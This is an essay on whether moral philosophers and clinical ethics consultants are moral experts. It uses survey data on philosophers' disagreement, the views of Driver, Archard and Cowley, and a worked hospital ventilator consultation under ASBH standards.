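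Good reasoning adds less when the premises are less likely to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a verdict depends on three premises, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being true. A philosopher always reasons validly from the premises, while her neighbour does so four times in five. The philosopher will have a sound argument 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the neighbour 58 per cent. If each premise has only a 60 per cent chance of being true, the figures drop to 22 and 17 per cent, and the philosopher's lead shrinks from about fifteen percentage points to about four.

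An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so these are not exactly the chances of being right. But they suggest that skill in argument helps most when people's starting points are fairly good. The further premise is therefore plausible if ordinary moral beliefs are mostly true, but much less plausible otherwise.

Lohmar gives the best support for this view by pointing out that nearly everyone relies on something like it. Before deciding, a person who is unsure whether she may accept a morally doubtful job usually looks for information, thinks about similar cases, asks herself whether the salary is influencing her, and talks to people whose judgment she respects. This would be pointless unless she expected it to make her more likely to get the answer right. Moral philosophers do the same things for much longer, with better training.

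The improvement might come from the information alone, so Lohmar imagines an average person who wonders how much to give to charity and already knows as much as philosophers do about what charities achieve. He first gives her far more time to think. Then he gives her the philosophical literature, including Singer's pond example and the criticisms of it, and the skill to assess it. Finally he gives her colleagues who will object to whatever she comes up with. Lohmar thinks each step would make her much more reliable, though he concedes that each extra hour of thinking alone would help her less than the one before.

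Anyone who recommends thinking before making a decision will find it hard to reject all of this. But two people could complete Lohmar's process and reach opposite conclusions, one that she must give away half her income and the other that giving is optional. Both would feel that they had made progress, and at least one of them would be wrong. Professional philosophers have been through something like this process, and they disagree a great deal.

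### How disagreement limits reliability

People who are all very reliable about a question must mostly agree on it, because most of them will give the correct answer. Disagreement therefore limits how reliable a group can be, and the limit is easy to calculate.

Suppose a hundred philosophers consider whether some act is required, permitted but not required, or forbidden. Forty-five say it is required, 35 say it is permitted but not required, and 20 say it is forbidden. Only one of these answers can be correct, so at most 45 of the philosophers are right. In general, a group's average accuracy on a question is the share of its members who give the correct answer, which cannot be larger than the share who give the most popular answer. Over several questions, the limit is the average of those largest shares.

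Nobody needs to know which answer is correct to do this calculation, but it assumes that the question has one correct answer for everyone. A relativist, who thinks that moral truth varies between people or cultures, could reject that assumption, but would then have trouble explaining how one person's verdicts could be more reliable than another's.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey was sent to 7,685 philosophers who work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and 1,785 completed it. Two of its questions were about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the trolley problem, a bystander can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge problem, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. The table gives the percentage of respondents who accepted each answer or leaned toward it. Respondents could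 choose more than one answer, so some rows add up to more than 100.

| Question | Answers | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which normative theory? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% | 37% |
| May people ordinarily eat animals and animal products? | Both 48%, only products such as milk and eggs 27%, neither 18%, other 10% | 48% |
| Footbridge problem | Don't push 56%, push 22%, other 22% | 56% |
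| Trolley problem | Switch 63%, don't switch 13%, other 23% | 63% |
| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | Yes 64%, no 19%, other 16% | 64% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18%, other 7% | 75% |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13%, other 5% | 82% |

If Cholbi's requirement is correct, the first row suggests that most philosophers are not moral experts. At least 63 per cent of the respondents did not favour the correct theory if it is one of the three listed, and at least 82 per cent did not pick it if it is some other theory.

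The respondents worked in every branch of philosophy, but the charts on *ethics data*, a website with the results of two surveys of ethicists, do not suggest that ethicists agree on theory either. In the larger survey, 364 people with graduate degrees in philosophy took part, more than nine in ten of them with some specialisation or competence in ethics. They too divided fairly evenly among the main theories.

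Philosophers agree more about cases. On average, at most 65 per cent of respondents could be right on the table's six questions about cases, and only if the most popular answer were correct every time. If capital punishment is permissible, only 18 per cent of respondents were right about it.

The wording of a question also affects the limit. The question about animals covers both meat and products such as milk and eggs. A question about milk and eggs alone would have a limit of roughly 75 per cent, because meat eaters and vegetarians would give the same answer. Dividing an issue into finer options lowers the limit without anyone changing their mind, so the percentages do not measure how reliable philosophers are in general.

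### Agreement on cases

One reply to the argument from disagreement is that rival theories often lead to the same verdict. A consequentialist may oppose the death penalty because she doubts that it deters murder. A deontologist may oppose it because the state will sometimes execute an innocent person, and a virtue ethicist because she thinks it expresses vengefulness. At most one of their theories is completely correct, but all three people could be right about the death penalty. Some philosophers hope that the theories will converge. *Are We climbing the same mountain?* describes the field as largely a war between three parties, and asks whether philosophers should instead learn from all three and build a view that more people could accept.

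This reply makes philosophers' verdicts look more reliable, but it may weaken the claim that knowing theory makes them so. In the footbridge problem, the simplest forms of consequentialism imply that the bystander should push the man, since one death is better than five. Thirty-one per cent of respondents favoured consequentialism, but only 22 per cent favoured pushing. Some of the consequentialists may hold subtler versions of the theory, on which pushing is wrong. Others probably find it obvious that nobody should push the man, and are more confident of this than of any theory. If philosophers from rival schools agree because they share intuitions, their agreement doesn't show that studying theory has improved their verdicts.

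Agreement among ethicists does not show that they are right either. In the larger survey of ethicists, 91 per cent of those who took a side thought that abortion should generally be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. But liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one, so shared politics may explain some of the agreement, though the conservatives did not always answer as one would expect. The figure fell to 51 per cent for the last three months. Ethicists may well be divided on the hard questions, where an adviser is most useful.

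### Better than whom, again

A divided group can still be more reliable than another group. Suppose the hundred philosophers split 45/35/20 as before, while the public splits 30/60/10 over the same three answers. If the first answer is correct, 45 per cent of the philosophers are right, compared with 30 per cent of the public. A randomly chosen philosopher is then more likely to be right than a randomly chosen member of the public, but is still more likely to be wrong than right. If the second answer is correct, the public does much better, with 60 per cent right compared with 35 per cent of the philosophers. The philosophers' disagreement is the same in both cases, so it neither supports nor refutes Singer's claim, which was only that philosophers do better than other people.

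Disagreement is a bigger problem for the view that experts must also meet some absolute standard. Lohmar considers such a requirement because someone who is badly biased, but slightly less so than everyone else, hardly counts as an expert. He mentions a threshold of 75 per cent but is sceptical of it, and prefers to require that experts do significantly better than chance. With three equally likely answers, chance is 33 per cent. A group split 45/35/20 on a question could beat that but could not reach 75 per cent, since at most 45 per cent of its members can be right. In the table, the average respondent could reach 75 per cent only on the questions about capital punishment and abortion. Lohmar thinks that ordinary people do better than chance on moral questions, and that philosophers are more reliable still and so probably qualify as experts.

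The limit also applies only to the average member of a group. One philosopher may be right about every question in the table, although people who don't already know the answers would have trouble identifying her. A group's majority verdict can also be more reliable than the verdicts of its individual members. If eleven people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. Philosophers' mistakes are not independent, because they read the same books and argue with one another, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, a government that has to rely on philosophers' verdicts would do better to ask a dozen of them, preferably from different schools, than one.

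## The view that good moral judgment does not depend on theory

Some philosophers think that knowing ethical theory has little to do with good moral judgment. They believe that people can judge well without ever studying theory, and can still judge badly after studying a great deal of it. This view matters to a government that consults philosophers, because asking a dozen instead of one helps only if philosophers judge well.

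Bina and colleagues discuss the philosopher Paulina Sliwa's example of Julie, who is honest, caring and kind. In every situation she meets, Julie does the right thing because it strikes her as right. If someone asks her to explain, she may just shrug, or say that it would be unkind not to help. Like the experienced nurse who has never thought about moral theory, Julie has verdict expertise without theory expertise, at least about situations in her own life. Sliwa invented her, so the example shows only that such a person is conceivable, though most people could probably name someone a little like her.

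Jason Stanley, writing on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2006), remarked that professional philosophers clearly don't regard even their colleagues who study the good as models of wisdom. He was willing to bet that hospital ethics boards rely less on moral philosophy than on sympathy, experience and insight. His wife, a physician, had pointed out that the members are often doctors whom other doctors respect for their humanity. This is one philosopher's impression, and people who know ethicists well may be hard to impress.

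If some people judge well without theory and others know theory but judge badly, theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for good judgment. It might still improve the judgment of most people who study it, as Singer believes, even though Julie judges well without it. Height similarly helps in basketball, although some short people play well and plenty of tall people play badly.

### Driver's comparison with language

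Driver (2013), in *Moral Expertise: Judgment, Practice, and Analysis*, thinks philosophers often disagree about moral experts because they have different abilities in mind. As Cholbi summarises her view, expert judges are especially good at reaching correct moral judgments, expert practitioners act well more often than other people, and expert analysts have greater insight into the nature of morality. Expert judges have verdict expertise, and expert analysts have something close to theory expertise.

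Driver compares morality with language. A fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet can all claim to be experts in Spanish, but none of them needs the others' abilities. A child who grows up in Madrid uses the subjunctive without thinking about it. A foreign linguist who has written a book on the subjunctive may still hesitate over it in conversation, and possibly neither can write a good poem.

Driver also holds that experts' judgments are typically automatic. Someone can judge this way and still believe in a moral theory, even a demanding one. She quotes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, who set out several dimensions for measuring pleasures and pains but did not expect anyone to go through the whole process before every moral judgment. A utilitarian can therefore admire Julie, believing that her acts are right because of their effects on people's happiness, even if she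 has never thought of them that way.

Cholbi points out that even a craft involves theory in a loose sense. A skilled woodworker may know no physics, but she knows general truths about how wood behaves. Similarly, Julie may have learned that grieving people seldom want advice. If knowledge like this counts as theory, perhaps nobody judges well without any, but it is still much less than expertise in ethical theory.

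Driver, too, treats expertise as comparative. A native speaker is an expert compared with a tourist, but not compared with her neighbours. Moral fluency would likewise make most adults experts compared with small children, but it would not give any of them, including ethicists, verdict expertise compared with other adults. Julie is more like a good editor, who speaks the same language as everyone else but is better at telling what sounds right.

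### Whether ordinary judgment settles what is right

Speakers have an authority over their language that people may not have over morality. Grammarians condemn "between you and I", but if nearly all English speakers came to use and accept it, it would become correct. It is much harder to believe that slavery would become right if nearly everyone approved of it.

John Rawls compared moral philosophy with linguistics in *A Theory of Justice*. *On some methods of ethics and linguistics* (Daniels, 1996) considers the analogy overstated. A linguist may have finished the main job after describing the rules behind a person's speech, but a philosopher who describes the principles behind a person's moral judgments still has to ask whether those principles are better than rival ones. Daniels thinks this is more like choosing between systems of logic than writing a grammar.

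This objection doesn't undermine Driver's use of the comparison, because she needs it only to show that the abilities are separate. She says in her notes that the comparison doesn't depend on human beings having an innate moral grammar, or even on moral claims being true. Some standard for calling judgments appropriate or inappropriate would be enough. But the comparison can't show that people who are good at sensing what their society's morality requires are right. Whether they are right depends on what makes moral judgments correct.

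Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. A respected man in ancient Athens might have known exactly how his neighbours thought a master should treat a slave, and treated his own slaves accordingly. Most realists would say that he was still badly wrong. Realism does not imply that good judges need theory, since people knew that willow bark relieved pain before they knew any chemistry. But they could tell whether the pain went away. Nobody can check Julie's verdicts or a philosopher's in that way, so a realist needs some other reason to think that either is reliable.

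Ordinary judgment has more authority if morality depends on a community's shared practices. An ethicist who told a whole community that it was wrong about promising would then be a little like a grammarian who told the people of Madrid that they could not speak Spanish. The community could still make mistakes, however. Most English speakers take "The editor the author the critic admired hired resigned" for gibberish, but a grammarian can show them that it follows the ordinary rules: the critic admired the author, who hired the editor, who resigned. Similarly, a community's moral rules may have implications that its members haven't noticed, and someone trained to work out implications may notice them first.

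Moral practice also includes criticism. Aristotle mentions contemporaries who thought slavery was contrary to nature, so Athenian moral practice already included disagreement about slavery. Bina and colleagues make a similar point about people like Julie. Someone may behave perfectly by the standards of her time and place, while a foreigner, a later generation or a neighbor finds some of her habits cruel. If she can't explain those habits, she will have little to say to these critics.

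### Archard's argument from common-sense morality

Archard argues that philosophers are not moral experts because their theories rest on moral knowledge that the public already has. Priaulx and colleagues report that he understands a moral expert as someone who commands knowledge about moral judgments that others do not. He defines common-sense morality as the set of moral maxims that ordinary people know and use in their daily lives, and he thinks modern moral philosophers anchor even their most developed theories in these maxims. A philosopher with a new theory of promising, for instance, will test it against the ordinary belief that people should keep their promises, and will change the theory if it fits badly enough.

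According to *Three Observations About Moral Philosophy Today*, a post on the blog Daily Nous, moral philosophers appear to have great confidence in common-sense morality and often treat judgments that agree with it as obviously correct. Jonathan Dancy, whose particularism Cholbi criticised, seems to trust ordinary judgment even more. In *philosophers dispensing advice*, Levine describes an interview in which Dancy said that philosophers should not give moral advice and implied that people's ethical judgments are already fairly good. Levine calls this controversial and notes that Rawls, Singer and others have defended moral claims that challenge what people believe.

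The main difficulty for Archard is that people who share all their starting points may still not draw the same conclusions. Anyone who can multiply knows enough to find out whether 391 is a prime number, but few people know offhand that it is 17 times 23. Moral beliefs can also have implications that few people have noticed. Most people believe that nobody deserves blame for what is outside her control. They also blame a drunk driver who kills a child far more than one who gets home safely, even if the only difference is that a child ran into the road. These commonsense beliefs are hard to reconcile. Someone who thinks the conflict through may reach a view of blame that few people held before, using only beliefs they already had.

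Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium expect that some of their initial moral judgments may change. *Two Conceptions of Common-Sense Morality* (2016) describes a tradition, influentially defended by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, of both interpreting and criticising common-sense morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as opposition to religious intolerance, as only "provisional fixed points". On some versions of the method, a person may even undergo something like a moral conversion, so a theory that begins in common sense can end far from it.

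Archard can reply that arithmetic settles whether 391 is prime, whereas logic does not settle which of our conflicting beliefs about blame to give up. To make that choice, a philosopher has to rely on the same sense of what is plausible as everyone else. This is a good reply, but it supports a narrower conclusion than his. It gives a reason to doubt only that philosophers are better at making this choice. They could still be better at the earlier steps, such as noticing the conflict, which a person has to do before making the choice.

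Archard's proposal that philosophers advise and coach the public also makes his position harder to defend. He wants people to "come to see why the better judgment is a better judgment", but a coach who can help them do this must have recognised the better judgment before they did. Priaulx and colleagues conclude that he differs little in substance from Singer and Gesang. Archard does grant philosophers a limited expertise in developing moral judgments fully, but he thinks the values of autonomy and democracy give them reason not to want others to defer to them.

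Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects the argument from common sense. He believes that other people should follow moral philosophers' advice, but, as Priaulx and colleagues note, he admits that he gives no specific argument for this. Refuting Archard would not supply one, because even if philosophers could have moral knowledge that the public lacks, someone would still have to show that they do.

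### Cowley on wisdom

Christopher Cowley rejects moral expertise more thoroughly than Archard does. Cowley's *Moral philosophy and the 'real world'* compares a philosopher with a dentist. A patient whose jaw hurts can refuse to have a tooth out, but unless he is a dentist himself, he can't sensibly dispute whether taking it out would stop the pain. The dentist may eventually point to the certificate on the wall and ask for trust. A distinguished moral philosopher whose friends criticise him for adultery cannot answer them by citing his credentials. He can ignore them, explain himself or make excuses, as any other adult could.

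This shows that a qualification in philosophy doesn't excuse anyone from answering criticism. Philosophers' verdicts may still be more reliable than other people's, because a person can be right more often than her critics and still owe them an answer. The dentist has another advantage, which is that everyone agrees he should stop the pain, so the patient can tell whether he succeeded. Bina and colleagues observe that people disagree about the ends of moral action.

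Cowley allows philosophers some expertise. A philosopher who has studied euthanasia may know the laws and policies of different countries, how well those policies have worked, and the published arguments for and against them. But Cowley denies that this knowledge makes the philosopher an expert on whether a particular patient ought to be allowed to kill himself. In an earlier paper, which Priaulx and colleagues quote, he argued that the main arguments about euthanasia are well known and that philosophers weigh them with intuitions, "like everyone else".

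Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, puts less trust in common moral knowledge. An Oxford University Press blog post (2016) quotes him as saying that questions about abortion, euthanasia and life support are very difficult. He thinks people who hold strong views on them without having studied the relevant metaphysics and moral theory are making a mistake and should be much more sceptical about their own beliefs. If he is right, laypeople should be less confident about hard cases, but it doesn't follow that philosophers should be more confident, since study might leave many of them just as puzzled, with better reasons for being so.

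Cowley would rather see philosophers seek wisdom, by which he means a serious and humble attempt to understand one's own life, other people's lives and the relations between them. He doesn't think a wise person can pass this on the way a dentist passes on advice. In his view it takes years of living, so there are no child geniuses in moral philosophy. It often shows less in what the wise person says than in the sensible things other people find themselves saying in her company. Cowley draws a similar contrast between moral theories and the ordinary meanings of words, and Baccarini's *On Cowley's Medical Ethics* connects it with the difference between knowing facts that one can state and knowing something from experience.

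People can be wise without studying philosophy, and Cowley has argued that studying it may even impede wisdom. His main example is David Benatar, whose book *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that people should not have children. Cowley is most troubled that three philosophers reviewed the book politely. They disagreed with its conclusion but treated it as a respectable position, and one recommended the book for making readers examine their assumptions. Cowley thinks that an ordinary visitor to a bookshop would see at once that something had gone wrong, and that years of training had stopped the reviewers from saying so.

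Cowley may be right that training encourages people to treat moral claims as moves in a game. But he offers no evidence that it usually does, and he concedes that the harm he fears to students would be hard to confirm. His test is also unreliable, because a bookshop visitor in a slave-owning society might have put down a book against slavery just as quickly. Benatar expects most readers to find his conclusion intolerable and attributes this to a biological disposition towards optimism, so their disgust can't settle whether he is wrong. Someone has to examine the argument, which Cowley quotes from the Amazon preview while saying he won't buy the book.

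The end of Cowley's essay suggests that ordinary moral thinking needs some help. Cowley imagines a beggar asking him for ten pounds. He can easily afford it, and none of the usual excuses seems good enough to him. He thinks he holds back because he would have no better reason to refuse the next beggar, or the one after that, until he had given away nearly everything, and any earlier stopping point would be arbitrary. Cowley takes his embarrassment to show the limits of philosophy. Yet moral philosophers, including Singer, whom he criticises for preaching, have closely studied how much people must give when there is always someone else in need. They have not agreed on an answer, but Cowley's refusal to give looks more like a problem for common sense than a reason to trust it.

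### Different experts for different situations

Bina and colleagues see no need to choose between the theorist and Julie. They argue that communities need both "epistemic authorities", who can give better guidance on moral questions, and "skilled agents", who reliably act well, because the former help others understand complicated cases and the latter show by example how to behave. People can learn a great deal from imitating skilled agents, even without any explanation.

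Some philosophers want to combine the two kinds of expertise. Julia Annas, for example, thinks that a moral expert must act well and be able to explain why. Bina and colleagues would welcome more people who can do both, but they object to requiring both, since that would leave very few experts to turn to. It would also disqualify Julie, even though her inability to explain herself does not make her less reliable.

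On this view, skilled agents are better guides than theorists to ordinary decisions, repeated acts and long relationships. Suppose a man wants to lend money to a friend who has just lost his job. A theorist could talk to him about generosity and respect, but a skilled agent would know that he shouldn't make the offer in front of the friend's children.

The theorist is more useful when a case is unfamiliar, the stakes are high, and principles or interests conflict. A city council with forty new flats and three hundred families on its list needs a rule for allocating them. Serving whoever applied first would favour families who heard about the flats early. A lottery would ignore how badly each family needs a home. Ranking by need might penalise a family that had worked hard to find a tolerable room. A theorist can set out these problems, ask which the council cares about most, and check that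 the rule treats similar families alike. Julie's sympathy might even mislead her here, because she will have met only some of the families.

Disagreement also makes the theorist more useful. Bina and colleagues observe that people who share the same standards can easily recognise those who live up to them, and nobody needs a long justification. But people with different values have to give one another reasons. The families who don't get a flat will want to know why, and they won't accept "it struck someone as right" as an explanation.

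Knowing theory is not enough, even for the flats. Bina and colleagues describe six capacities that G. Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu think a reliable moral judge must have. A philosophy degree may well teach two of them, skill in logic and a grasp of moral concepts. The other four are knowledge of the relevant facts, willingness to change one's mind, avoidance of bias, and an understanding of how things look to other people, and a housing officer may have more of these than a professor.

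This division of labour does not show that the theorist's verdict about the flats would be correct. Bina and colleagues suggest that defenders of epistemic authorities should credit those authorities with a kind of understanding that does not require truth, on which someone can understand a false moral theory very well. Such a person can help the council see what it is choosing between and still recommend the wrong rule. Julie's good record comes from other kinds of situations, so it is weak evidence that she would judge this one correctly. On the hardest questions, some people may be able to explain the options better than anyone else, but there may be nobody the council has good reason to trust to choose between those options.

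The kind of expertise a situation requires can also change. For a long time, roasting a chicken for guests was an ordinary kindness, and Julie would have known whom to invite and whom to seat together. Once a guest asks what gives her the right to serve it, she needs a moral argument or help from someone who knows one.

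## Medical ethics as expertise limited to one field

Julie judges well about guests and friends because she has dealt with them all her life. Someone who has worked on hospital wards for years might similarly come to judge well about ventilators, yet be no wiser than her neighbours about war or taxation. Many hospitals rely on something like this limited expertise when they offer clinical ethics consultation, in which an ethicist or a small team helps staff, patients and families with a morally difficult case.

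Expertise in one field is easier to acquire than general moral expertise, partly because, as Mintz-Woo observed, there are fewer facts to master. The same problems also recur. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), which sets standards for American consultants, lists two dozen typical concerns in the review draft of the third edition of its *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*. They include refusals of treatment, disputes over who should decide, and requests for treatment that doctors consider futile. A consultant who handles forty cases a year will see most of these several times within a few years.

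However, practice does not guarantee good judgment. A consultant may learn that a family stopped quarrelling, but not whether it was right to turn off the ventilator.

Knowing a field can also keep people from accepting arguments that seem sound only in the abstract. In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who, for the same reason, watches his cousin drown. The two seem equally wicked, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. *Fifty Years of Killing and Letting Die* rejects the argument and warns philosophers against using such analogies to judge clinical cases. These analogies tend to leave out the medical practices involved in real decisions about dying patients.

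### The ventilator case as a consultation

ASBH's draft describes the usual steps of a consultation. In the case of the unconscious woman whose children disagree, they might go as follows.

A doctor phones the ethics consultant and asks whether the team may turn the ventilator off. The consultant doesn't answer right away, because the caller may have left something out and the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) advises consultants to decline informal questions about a particular patient. She opens a formal consultation, tells both of the patient's children, and restates the question as "who should decide for this patient, and on what basis?" Restating it takes analytical skill and a little moral judgment, since it changes a question about what to do into one about who decides.

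Next she needs clinical facts, so she reads the medical record and asks the neurologist how likely the woman is to wake. Suppose he thinks it unlikely but expects to be much surer in ten days. Even if the consultant is a physician, she should leave medical advice to the doctors treating the patient.

The consultant next considers the law on who may decide for the woman, who never appointed anyone. If local law gives the woman's adult children equal authority, the consultant should know this and explain it. If either child wants legal advice, the consultant should refer the question to the hospital's lawyers.

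She also draws on professional consensus. Bioethicists broadly agree that relatives should follow the patient's known wishes. If they don't know them, they should try to decide as the patient would have, which is called substituted judgment, and if they can't do that, they should do what is best for her. Bioethicists also broadly agree that withdrawing a treatment is morally no different from withholding it, other things being equal. This matters to the son, who says he could have accepted never starting the ventilator but cannot bear to switch it off.

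The family meeting takes mediation skill. The consultant talks to each child alone beforehand and learns that the son has heard the prognosis only from his sister, whom he doesn't trust. At the meeting she has the neurologist explain it to him directly. She then asks both children what their mother said, and when. The daughter remembers her saying, after a neighbour's stroke, that she never wanted to end up like that. The son remembers her saying she would fight to the end, but she said it while being treated for a cancer she expected to recover from. The consultant suspects that the remark about the neighbour is the better guide. Her judgment is partly about evidence and partly about which of a person's remarks ought to count.

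Moral theory plays a small part. ASBH expects it mainly to help consultants name the values behind people's positions. The son has been saying that "you don't give up on family", and it may help him to hear that he seems to hold two beliefs, one about loyalty, which his sister shares, and one about the worth of any human life.

Finally, the consultant judges that the family could acceptably withdraw the ventilator now or wait ten days. She rules out one doctor's suggestion that the team withdraw it overnight and tell the children afterwards. She recommends another meeting in ten days. ASBH calls this a recommendation about process, which is the most common kind, but it also has moral content because the woman will spend those ten days on a machine she may not have wanted.

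Suppose that by the next meeting the neurologist is sure the patient will not wake, and two old friends have independently reported that she explicitly refused this kind of treatment. The consultant may now conclude that only withdrawing treatment is justifiable, and ASBH would expect her to explain why continuing it is not. If the son still objects, the hospital can use its dispute procedure and, as a last resort, the courts.

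The consultant spent most of her time on facts, law and conversation. But her job also required moral judgments, because someone had to decide which options were acceptable before the family could choose among them.

### What consultants have to know

ASBH divides a consultant's competencies into knowledge, skills and personal attributes. Moral reasoning and ethical theory together make up one of nine areas of knowledge. The others include health law, the course of common illnesses, the hospital's own policies and the beliefs of the people it serves. Every member of a consultation team needs at least a basic grasp of all nine areas, and for each area at least one member needs an advanced grasp. A consultant who works alone needs advanced knowledge of all nine. ASBH also requires attributes such as courage, humility and honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. It no longer supports consultation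 by a full ethics committee, because some hospitals had relied on the committee's size to make up for knowledge that no member had.

Consultants must be able to identify and justify a range of ethically acceptable options. A beginner can list the options, while an advanced consultant can weigh them and give reasons. ASBH tells consultants to recommend against a course they consider unethical but to be careful about recommending a single course when several seem acceptable. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi, 2018) reports that the 1998 edition of ASBH's guidance allowed consultants to give personal moral opinions if they justified them and labelled them as their own. The 2011 edition instead treated recommending one of several justified options as unacceptably authoritarian.

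ASBH has since published the third edition, which it promotes as a way of getting ethics work recognised as skilled practice "rather than opinion-based support". The same publicity quotes the ethicist Ryan Pferdehirt, who thinks that doing ethics well depends on having the right skills and not the right opinion. This understates what the job requires, because a consultant who tells a doctor not to withdraw a ventilator overnight is giving an opinion, and it matters whether that opinion is right. However, there is no agreed way to check. The draft concedes that the final outcome alone cannot show whether a consultation was good, which is one reason ASBH puts so much weight on following a sound process.

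### Three levels of expertise

Gasparetto and colleagues distinguish three levels of ethics expertise, each more controversial than the last. The lowest, which they call "unproblematic", is knowledge of ethical theories, the bioethics literature, professional guidelines and some law. The second is normative expertise, the ability to analyse a moral problem, find a plausible solution and argue convincingly that it is good, or at least better than the alternatives. The highest is practical wisdom, which a person has when acting well has become second nature. They think consultants should have the first two, but leave open whether consultants also need practical wisdom.

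The unproblematic level of expertise in medical ethics combines expertise in ethical theory with knowledge of the field's rules. Normative expertise is closer to expertise in knowing what is right but does not guarantee it, because a convincing argument can have a false conclusion. Practical wisdom combines judging well with living well.

Gasparetto and colleagues accept that a consultant who argues for solutions is not neutral. They think she should be fair to everyone involved and open about her arguments, including her own convictions, but not indifferent to the values at stake or to the outcome. She should listen to the son as carefully as to the daughter. If he turned out to be living on his mother's pension, she should also ask whether he was thinking of his mother's good or his own.

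Defenders of ethics consultants answer the fear that a consultant will impose her views by saying that a recommendation is only advice. A surgeon can recommend an operation without deciding whether the patient will have it. This is a good answer to the worry about power, but it doesn't show that a consultant's advice is worth having. Even a family that is free to ignore the advice would want it to be good.

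### Whether consultants can justify their recommendations

Some critics think the whole field is a mistake. In *An Ethics Expertise for Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Rasmussen (2011) reconstructs their argument in four steps:

1. Clinical ethics consultation is legitimate only if it can offer expertise in moral matters.
2. Expertise in moral matters is knowledge of a single moral truth that applies to everyone.
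3. It is absurd, false or gravely immoral to claim that professional training gives consultants such knowledge.
4. So the field is illegitimate.

A defender could attack the first step by arguing that many apparent moral conflicts are really failures of communication, as the son's mistrust of the prognosis partly was. Rasmussen does not think this is enough, because people understand ethics to be a main part of what the service offers. She instead attacks the second step by separating "moral expertise" from "ethics expertise". An ethics expert can analyse moral arguments and knows what people in the field broadly accept, for example that doctors may remove life support from a brain-dead patient. The expert's recommendations depend on the premises she and the family start from, so nobody has to treat them as binding. She should also know when to call someone else. For example, a Jehovah's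 Witness who is unsure which components of blood she may accept might do better to ask a religious leader.

This answers the critics' argument, because a hospital can have good reason to employ someone who has ethics expertise in this sense. It resembles Mintz-Woo's defence of philosophers, applied to a single field. But it gives no reason to think the consultant's verdicts are especially reliable, and Rasmussen discusses evidence that they may not be. In 1993 Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking published a study of what ethics consultants recommended for patients in a persistent vegetative state. The recommendations varied so much that Fox and Stocking thought readers might find the variation troubling, though they denied that it showed a lack of expertise. Rasmussen suggests that a better test would be whether consultants reject the same options and identify similar ranges of acceptable ones.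 This test suits the job as ASBH describes it. Still, if consultants disagree about which course is required, their reliability is limited in the same way as philosophers'.

Brummett and Salter (2019), in *Taxonomizing Views of Clinical Ethics Expertise*, classify the positions in this dispute by whether they hold that clinical ethicists can offer justified recommendations about what people should do in active patient cases. People who think ethicists can't do this disagree about why, and about what ethicists can offer instead. Four more questions arise for those who think ethicists can. The table shows how two consultants who both believe they can justify their recommendations might answer these four questions in the ventilator case.

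| Question | One consultant | Another consultant |
|---|---|---|
| How does she arrive at the recommendation? | She studies the record and works it out alone | She develops it with the family and staff |
| What kind of recommendation is it? | Withdraw the ventilator | Either withdraw it now or review the case in ten days |
| How does she justify it? | By a moral theory she believes to be true | By standards that bioethicists accept |
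| How does she communicate it? | In a written note | In conversation with both children, and then in a note |

The case for ethicists' authority depends heavily on what counts as an ethical claim. Brummett and Salter count any claim about what someone should do. By that definition, "phone the son before the meeting" is an ethical claim, and a competent consultant can easily justify it. They acknowledge that if the term covered only claims about contentious issues such as abortion and euthanasia, few people would defend ethicists' authority to settle them.

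Brummett (2022), in *Burying the basilisk of bioethics*, goes further and argues that the old dispute is over. He thinks that people who deny ethicists' expertise either hold an untenable view of moral justification or equivocate on phrases such as "moral recommendation" and "furnish answers". For example, one theorist may say that consultants don't furnish answers, because they shouldn't tell the son whether all human life is sacred, while another says that they do, because they tell him that his sister has as much say as he has. The two don't disagree, because they are using the phrase differently. Brummett would rather ask how much moral content a consultant's expertise has, and he allows that it may be "thick" on some issues and "thin" on others. A consultant might be firm that an informed patient may refuse an amputation but have little to say about what makes a life worth prolonging.

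Brummett is probably right that much of the dispute is about the meaning of words. But he defines ethics expertise as the ability to give justified moral recommendations, and two well-informed consultants might each have good reasons for opposite recommendations. Consultants' ability to justify their recommendations therefore doesn't establish that they are experts in knowing what is right.

### Professional consensus and moral truth

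Consultants usually justify their recommendations by appeal to what bioethicists, professional bodies and the law accept. Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, calls this Conventional Ethics and contrasts it with Real Ethics, the attempt to find out what is morally right, regardless of what people have agreed. He lists ten norms that bioethicists treat as settled, including the standards for decisions relatives make on a patient's behalf and the equivalence of withholding and withdrawing treatment. People from various moral and religious traditions reject at least some of these norms. Shea argues that Conventional Ethics dominates the profession, and quotes Mark Aulisio and Robert Arnold, two of the main writers of ASBH's standards, who consider moral truth in a deep sense "irrelevant" to consultation. They think the question is most often who should be allowed to decide.

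Shea makes three objections to Conventional Ethics. It is supposed to avoid taking sides between moral outlooks, but it takes a moral position itself by giving enormous weight to patients' autonomy. It also does not address the real disagreement. Finally, some people who consult an ethicist want to know what is right, but are told what the profession accepts.

One of his examples is close to the ventilator case. A patient will remain permanently unconscious, and the hospital's policy classes life support for such patients as inappropriate. The doctor wants to withdraw it, but the family wants it continued because they believe that life is good in itself, even without consciousness. A consultant who applies the policy will tell them that withdrawal is ethically permissible. The family already knew that the hospital thought so, and wanted someone to consider whether the hospital was right.

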